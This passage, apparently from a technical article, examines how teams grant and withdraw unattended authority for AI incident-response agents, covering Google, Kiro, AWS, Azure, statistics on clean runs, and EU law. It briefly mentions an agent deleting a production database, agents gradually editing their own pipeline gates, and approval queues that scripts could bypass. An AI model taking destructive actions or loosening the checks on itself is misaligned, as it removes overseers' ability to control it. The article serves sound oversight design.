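The team can also compare the agent's proposals with engineers' choices by running the agent in shadow mode. The agent investigates live alerts but can't change anything, and the engineer picks a repair without seeing the agent's proposal. Agreement alone is weak evidence of quality. If engineers choose a restart for 80% of alerts, an agent that always proposes a restart will agree with them 80% of the time. The agent and the engineer may also both be wrong. Disagreements are more informative if someone later works out which choice was better.

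With a small change, the same method can measure how much a proposal sways the reviewer. Engineers would choose a repair unaided in a randomly selected half of the incidents and see the agent's proposal first in the rest. Suppose the agent proposes a restart every time. If engineers choose a restart 40% of the time unaided and approve it 85% of the time when it is proposed, the proposal is changing many of their decisions. The team would also need to record how often the restarts work to judge whether that influence is good.

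### The figures an honest report needs

A single percentage can't describe both the agent's work and the people's. A vendor or team that reports on an operations agent should give at least these figures, as counts over a stated period:

- eligible incidents, with the rule for eligibility, and how many the agent attempted
- incidents that the agent finished without a person, and how many reopened within a stated time
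- escalations, takeovers, and proposals that people approved unchanged, altered or rejected
- harmful repairs, how many of them nobody stopped, and how the team looked for them
- human minutes across all eligible incidents, including setup, audits and clean-up, with a comparable figure from before the agent
- planted proposals shown and caught, and good proposals that reviewers refused

The report should break these figures down by type of action. If an agent makes 390 harmless restarts and 10 database changes, 5 of them harmful, its overall harm rate is only 1.25%, but its harm rate for database changes is 50%. The report should also name the version of the agent and its model.

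## When is human approval withdrawn, and when does it come back?

Teams usually stop approving an agent's repairs one kind at a time. For example, they may let it restart a stateless service without asking but still approve its other repairs. If those restarts fail, or production behaves oddly, a person may have to approve them again. Google's published scheme covers both removing human approval and restoring it.

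### How Google extends authority

Each type of incident starts under human approval. AI Operator investigates, then proposes and prepares a repair, and an engineer decides whether to run it. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, the agent may act alone on a type of incident only after a sustained, statistically significant record of success, measured against cases that human experts have verified. It currently repairs minor incidents unattended but needs approval for critical operations. Google wants to hand over routine work such as local capacity shortages and known, short-lived task failures.

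"Success" here means matching the repair recorded as correct for a past incident. Google grades these records by how it obtained them. For Bronze records, a program labels the repair using rules of thumb. A program also produces Silver records, but Google has calibrated them against expert-checked cases and requires a minimum quality. Experts verify Gold records.

The grades matter because wrong labels distort the agent's score. Suppose the agent picks the right repair in 95 of 100 incidents, but the automatic labels are wrong in 10 of the 100. The agent will appear to be right only about 86 times. Wrong labels that inflate the score are more dangerous. If the labelling program marks "restart" as the answer to every memory alert, an agent that always restarts the payment service gets full marks, even though the faulty release is still running. Google has experts check a varied sample of incidents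 and uses the results to correct the scores.

Every night, Google tests the agent on recent real incidents. A language model grades the reasoning and the tool calls, and a conventional program grades the final repair. The program accepts only an exact match, so for the payment service it would accept "roll payments back from version 41 to version 40" but not "roll back". Google also uses the tests to help decide whether to release a new version of the agent. After a failure, the grading model can write a critique and file a bug report with a plan for fixing the agent.

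This is a demanding test of whether the agent would have done what an expert endorsed. Like any replay, it can't show how the service would have responded to a different repair. An agent that finds a better repair gets no credit, but that only delays its promotion. A mistake in a Gold record is worse, because an agent could gain authority by repeating it.

### The gateway and the Red Button

AI Operator can't carry out its own repairs. It has to send them to Actus, a separate gateway that Google also calls an actuation agent, although its safety checks are deterministic. Suppose AI Operator wants to drain traffic from one location:

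1. Actus offers the agent a filtered list of tools, and the agent asks for an evaluation of the drain.
2. Actus fills in the parameters and turns the request into an exact plan.
3. It performs a dry run, confirms that the action targets an open incident, and looks for other actions in progress that could conflict. For a drain, it also verifies that enough capacity is available and applies a global rate limit.
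4. It compares the plan's risk with the agent's current authority, then either runs the plan or asks an engineer.
5. Afterwards, it keeps checking the infrastructure to see whether the repair worked.

Human approval comes back at step 4, where Actus sends the request to an engineer if the risk score is high or production looks abnormal, even if the agent may normally make that repair alone. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe this downgrade as applying to the individual request, so the next drain can presumably run unattended once conditions are normal. That suits a regional peak, which passes by itself. It would not be enough after a harmful repair, because the agent would still have the same weakness once production returned to normal.

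For the worst outages, engineers have a "Red Button" that lets them pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or revoke the permission to act unattended across the whole fleet. People must then choose the repairs themselves in the most complicated incidents, perhaps after months of leaving routine ones to the agent. Relying on people in this way is hard to reconcile with Google's view that preserving manual repair skills is counterproductive. A team that adopts the button should hold drills in which it is pressed and people practise choosing the repairs.

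Google publishes very little about how well the scheme works. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't report:

- how many repairs ran unattended, and how many of those failed or did harm
- how often Actus sent a request back to an engineer, and how often the engineer refused it
- what success rate an agent needs for promotion, or over how many cases
- whether Google has ever revoked the agent's authority for a type of incident

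The second figure would be especially useful. If engineers approved 99% of the downgraded requests, then either the risk score is too cautious or the engineers are not reviewing the requests closely.

### An investigator with read-only access

The team that runs the servers behind Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, gives its own agent much less authority. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, when responses from an AI model were stalling partway through. In less than 14 minutes, the agent had narrowed the cause to a production bug or capacity scaling and posted its diagnosis, with evidence against the other explanations and a recommended next step. The on-call engineer read this and typed a one-sentence decision.

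The agent can't repair anything in AWS because its accounts there are read-only. It may post findings on the ticket and draft new playbooks, which engineers review. The engineer decides whether to escalate a problem or fix it. Within those limits, the agent does work that people would rarely attempt at night. In an earlier incident, for example, it matched every failed response to its routing record and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two isolated groups of servers.

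Somarouthu reports that 96.9% of the agent's tool calls are reads and says the rest can be gated. The percentage is a poor guide to risk, because at that rate an agent that makes 1,000 calls makes 31 that are not reads, and PocketOS lost its database to a single request. The read-only accounts are much better protection because they block every change to AWS.

The team stores each engineer's correction as a lesson and adds it to every future session. Engineers don't have to repeat themselves, but a bad lesson would also reach every session. Somarouthu admits that the software for capturing lessons once accepted whatever text was pending. A false lesson leads to wrong diagnoses when the agent only investigates, but if the agent could restart services, it might make the same wrong restart every night. A team that extends an agent's authority therefore also needs to control what the agent learns.

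### Approval in the AWS and Azure products

AWS Ops Agent needs an engineer's approval for every change, even if its past changes succeeded and an identical one was approved the day before. The agent can investigate by itself, but changes to resources are off by default, according to AWS's *What's new*. To allow them, a customer must register a role for the agent in each account and then switch on agent actions.

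Each approval covers only one action. AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), a ready-made set of permissions for the role, is for "operator-approved" changes. *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* (Takayama, 2026) found that the policy permits almost everything outside identity and credential management, but AWS treats these permissions as an upper limit. When the engineer approves an action, AWS issues temporary credentials that cover only that operation on the resources it targets, and only if the operation is on AWS's list of supported actions. According to AWS's *ApprovalAction*, the approval also carries the identifier of one paused tool call, so it doesn't extend to the agent's next request.

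Takayama tested the agent on two repairs. In the first, he had deleted a firewall rule that a database needed. The agent planned to restore the rule, but AWS blocked the change because the operation was not on the list of allowed actions, even though the role permitted it. In the second, the agent asked to add a missing network route, Takayama approved, and the application recovered. A short list of allowed actions is safer, but it means people have to make some simple repairs themselves.

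AWS also describes a pipeline in which the only human step is approving a code change. The agent's plan goes to Kiro, which edits the code and opens a pull request, and approving the pull request triggers deployment. That one approval covers the diagnosis, the fix and the release, so the reviewer has much more to judge than when approving a network route.

Azure SRE Agent lets customers withdraw the requirement for human approval themselves. Microsoft's guide recommends Review mode, in which the agent asks before acting, for production incidents. Review is the default for the agent as a whole, but the guide lists Autonomous as the default for each incident response plan, the settings that tell the agent how to handle a class of incidents. A customer who creates a plan and keeps the default could therefore have an agent that acts on production incidents without asking. The agent's permissions,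 which are read-only by default, would still limit what it can do.

Review mode's Approve and Deny buttons also appear only for operations on Azure infrastructure. The agent can send emails, post messages and query outside systems without approval unless the customer adds separate controls. Microsoft provides tool approval policies for this, including for connections to other clouds. An email to the wrong customers is as hard to take back as many infrastructure changes, so a team should decide which of these actions need approval before connecting the agent.

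Microsoft advises customers to start in Review mode, watch what the agent proposes for two to four weeks, and switch a trigger to Autonomous mode once they consistently approve its proposals. Microsoft's guide has no rule for switching back to Review.

### Promotion and demotion on a network

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, a June 2026 paper on Azure's network agents, has rules for when human approval is withdrawn and when it comes back. At the first level of trust, the agent only advises. At the second, it acts with prior approval. At the third, it acts alone and a person reviews the work afterwards, and at the fourth, it acts alone in approved categories of incident. A further level lets it refine its own procedures. Including the third level is sensible, because the team can find mistakes in unattended repairs before it stops checking every one.

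To move up a level, the agent has to meet thresholds for five measures over a minimum period: correct resolutions, time to resolution, unnecessary or wrong actions, automatic rollbacks, and human overrides. If too many repairs fail in one category within a set time, the agent drops to a lower level for that category. If failures rise across all categories, the whole system can return to only giving advice. Repeated human overrides trigger a review and possibly a demotion.

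The global rule catches small declines across many categories, which the category rules can miss. Suppose a model update makes the agent slightly worse at everything, and one of 20 repairs fails in each of ten categories. A rule that tolerates one failure per category would not trigger, even though ten of the 200 repairs failed. Overrides are a less dependable signal at the higher levels, because engineers can't override proposals they no longer see.

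The paper reports no critical incidents, no action that exceeded its predicted blast radius, and automatic rollbacks in "a small percentage" of attempts. It doesn't give the number of unattended repairs, which makes the safety results hard to judge. Zero critical incidents would be strong evidence of safety over 500,000 repairs but very little over 50. The paper also omits the values of the promotion and demotion thresholds.

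The only safety figure is that the agent acted unnecessarily in less than 5% of cases, none of which visibly affected customers. If agents on a network handled 1,000 incidents a day, a rate just under 5% would still mean almost 50 unnecessary changes daily, each using some spare capacity while it lasts.

The five systems differ most in what it takes to bring approval back:

| System | What runs without approval | What brings approval back |
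|---|---|---|
| Google's AI Operator | Repairs of minor incidents | High risk or abnormal production, for one request; the Red Button, for all agents |
| Kiro's triage agent | Investigation and notes on tickets | Nothing to bring back, since it makes no repairs in AWS |
| AWS Ops Agent | Investigation | Nothing to bring back, since every change needs approval |
| Azure SRE Agent | Whatever the customer sets to Autonomous | The customer changes the setting |
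| Azure's network agents | Repairs in approved categories | Too many failures, in one category or overall |

### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose a team wants to withdraw approval for one repair and has never seen it fail. If the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The team can rule out a failure rate of *p* or more with 95% confidence once

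(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For a failure rate of 1%, this takes 299 runs. The table also shows how long a team would wait if the service needed the repair twice a week.

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed with no failures | Time at two a week |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 15 weeks |
| 5% | 59 | 30 weeks |
| 1% | 299 | 2.9 years |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 29 years |

One failure lengthens the wait. The team then needs 473 runs to rule out a failure rate of 1%, which takes about four and a half years.

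The two to four weeks that Microsoft advises would give this team four to eight repairs. After eight successes, the true failure rate could still be as high as 31%, and after four it could be as high as 53%. The advice makes more sense for a repair that the agent proposes 20 times a day, so a minimum number of repairs would be a better rule than a number of weeks.

The runs also have to come from the same model. If the vendor replaces the model every six months, the team sees only 52 repairs with each one. Even with no failures, 52 runs can't rule out a failure rate of 5.5%. Somarouthu describes the model in Kiro's triage agent as a setting that the team can change at run time. That is convenient for a read-only agent that investigates problems, but if an agent makes repairs unattended, each change of model would weaken the evidence for letting it do so.

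Changes to the service have the same effect. A hundred safe restarts of the payment service when it had six pods are weak evidence that restarting it with two is safe. The restarts are also not fully independent. If one faulty release caused 40 of them, those 40 are mostly evidence about that fault.

A large company can collect runs faster by combining services. If 50 services each need a restart twice a week, 299 runs take about three weeks. But each service then contributes only about six runs, and six successes are compatible with a failure rate of 39% in that service. Combining services is reasonable if they restart in the same way, but it would hide a single service that loses its customers' shopping baskets at every restart.

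Google's nightly tests can also shorten the wait. A new model can attempt 299 past incidents overnight, and the team can compare its choices with the verified ones. This can quickly reveal that a new model is worse. But the tests only replay past incidents, so a new model that passes should probably still spend some time under human approval, though less than an agent with no record.

### How low does the failure rate have to be?

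The 1% target is only an example, because the right figure depends on how much disruption a failed restart causes and how much waiting for approval causes. Suppose waiting for an engineer prolongs each incident by 10 minutes and a failed restart adds an hour. Letting the agent act alone then causes less disruption overall as long as fewer than one restart in six fails, even if the engineer would have stopped every bad one. Ruling out a failure rate of one in six takes 17 clean runs, or about two months.

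Now suppose a failure would take up 100 hours, as a lost database might. The break-even rate falls to one in 600, so the team would need 1,796 clean runs, which would take more than 17 years at two a week. A team relying on simple statistics could therefore justify withdrawing approval quickly for minor, reversible repairs, but almost never for rare, destructive ones.

The calculation favours approval because it assumes a perfect reviewer. An engineer who catches only some bad proposals prevents only some of the damage, so letting the agent act alone could still be better at a higher failure rate than the calculation suggests. This is a reason to drop approval for minor repairs, and to improve the review or make the action reversible for destructive ones.

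A proof can sometimes replace the test runs. On 1 December, AWS announced a preview of Greenlight, a service that uses mathematical logic to verify that an agent will stay within rules the customer writes. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) describes it as an answer to agents that are "constantly waiting on humans". If a proof shows that the agent can't delete a volume through the system the proof covers, even many test runs would add little. But restarting the wrong service may break no rule, so the team still needs those 17 or 299 runs to learn how often restarts work.

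### The 95% rule

Some teams may prefer a simpler test: stop requiring human approval for a type of action once engineers approve about 95% of the agent's proposals unchanged. Jarmak traces this threshold to a single DevOps.com article by the practitioner Bala Priya C, and notes that it is "stated, not measured". Under the article's approach, irreversible and far-reaching actions always need human approval, whatever the approval rate.

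The threshold is based on how often engineers agree with the agent's proposals, while the calculation above counts failed repairs. An engineer may approve a repair that then fails, or reject one that would have worked. The two imaginary teams with the same 97% approval rate would both meet the threshold, although one of them let most of its agent's bad proposals run.

A 95% approval rate also needs a sample size. A team that approved 19 of 20 proposals has reached the threshold, but the true approval rate could be anywhere from about 75% to 99.9%. Even a true rate of 95% leaves one proposal in 20 that an engineer would have changed or refused. At two repairs a week, about five of these would run without approval each year. That does no harm if the engineers merely preferred a different repair, but if they had been catching bad repairs, those repairs would now go ahead.

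In the better procedure Jarmak suggests, the team defines the class of action, what counts as a correct outcome, and which failures would prevent promotion before collecting any data. It then records every proposal, including those that people rejected, changed or left to expire. A record of executed repairs alone would omit the mistakes that reviewers stopped, which are the best available evidence of what the agent would do without review. The agent's authority then grows one step at a time and only within that class of action, so a good record on restarts doesn't give it more authority over rollbacks.

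Requiring a high approval rate is still a useful first filter, because an agent isn't ready to make a type of repair alone if engineers keep rejecting it. Once they approve nearly all of its proposals, the team can start looking at the outcomes of the repairs, and plant some bad proposals to check whether engineers read them before approving.

### Taking authority back

Restoring human approval should require much less evidence than withdrawing it. If a team restores approval unnecessarily, engineers answer some extra requests for a while, which does less harm than waiting too long while the agent keeps making bad repairs.

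Suppose the team accepted a failure rate of 1%. Even if that rate is correct, there is an 18% chance of at least one failure in 20 runs, so one failure doesn't show that the agent has got worse. Two or more failures would be stronger evidence, because the chance of that is only 1.7%. But waiting for a second failure could miss a real decline. If the failure rate had risen to 10%, there would still be a 39% chance of fewer than two failures in 20 runs, which would take ten weeks at two repairs a week.

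A limit on failures within a time window, like Azure's, works well for a frequent, harmless repair because the evidence arrives quickly. If a repair is rarer or can do real damage, the team should require human approval again after the first harmful failure and investigate. It should do the same if the model, the agent's tools or the service changes substantially, even if nothing has failed yet.

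What happens after a failure should depend on its cause. If the agent restarted two pods when only two were running, someone can correct the limit and test the correction, and most of the agent's earlier record still applies. If nobody can explain why the agent chose the wrong service, its earlier successes are less reassuring, because the same error could recur in any of the cases they covered. In that case, another month without failures wouldn't help much, because it would include only about eight repairs.

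### Actions that always need a person

For some actions, such as deleting production databases, the team can't collect a useful record, because no one would let an agent delete 299 of them to test whether it picks the right ones. AWS's agent refuses to delete resources even when its role permits the deletion and an engineer approves it, and tells the engineer to do it with their own credentials. The agent also refuses to change the permission boundaries that restrict it, or to pass a role to another service, which could indirectly give it more power.

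The ban on an agent changing its own boundaries points to a second permanent limit, on changing the rules of the pipeline it works in. *From Assistance to Agency* (Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan, 2026) examines agents in deployment pipelines, the automated steps that test and release code. It distinguishes work inside a pipeline, such as writing a patch or repeating a test, from changes to the pipeline's rules, such as its approval gates and rollback thresholds. No system it examined could change those rules without human approval.

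Barnes and colleagues worry that this could change gradually. A team lets its agent write patches, then edit the files that define the pipeline, then adjust a deployment threshold that keeps causing false alarms. Each step looks reasonable, but by the end the agent is setting the conditions for its own releases. At the top level of the Azure network scheme, an agent refines its own procedures, which comes close to this. It would be safer for people to approve each new procedure, as Kiro's engineers review new playbooks.

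A permanent approval requirement works only if the gate that enforces it can't be bypassed. Jarmak built a queue to reserve certain decisions for people, but found that scripts could get around it when some components were missing. To find such gaps, a team can copy the gate into a test environment and disable each of its dependencies in turn. It should also let requests time out, reuse an old approval, and try to reach the tool by another route. If a rejected action runs in any of these tests, the gate is recording human decisions without enforcing them.

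### What the law requires

In some industries, a team can't remove approval just because its agent performs well. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. Article 9 requires them to have procedures to ensure that all changes to their computer systems are recorded, tested, assessed, approved, implemented and verified in a controlled way. The detailed rules, in Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, also require those who approve changes to be independent of those who request and implement them.

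Neither text mentions AI agents or says that a person must approve each restart. A bank could reasonably argue that its change managers approve a class of repairs in advance, with fixed limits, and that the agent only carries them out. It would be much harder to defend an agent that proposes, approves and makes a change itself, because nobody independent has approved it. The rules allow emergency changes, but the firm must have safeguards for them and must document, reassess and approve them afterwards. This resembles the stage at which the network agents act first and a person reviews the work later. A supervisor may take a stricter view, so a bank should settle the question before it switches a trigger to Autonomous.

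The EU's AI Act is less likely to apply. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems. They must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. Article 14 doesn't generally require them to approve every action. Something like Google's Red Button could meet part of the requirement, though an agent stopped halfway through a repair might not be in a safe state.

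The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI systems that serve as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure. Its recitals describe safety components narrowly, as systems that directly protect physical infrastructure or people's health and property, such as one that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. The list therefore probably covers an agent that manages a data centre's fire protection, but probably not one that rolls back payment software, even at a large cloud provider.

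The EU has also postponed these duties, which were due to apply from August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply to high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. A bank whose agent restarts payment pods may never have a duty under Article 14, but its duties under DORA already apply.
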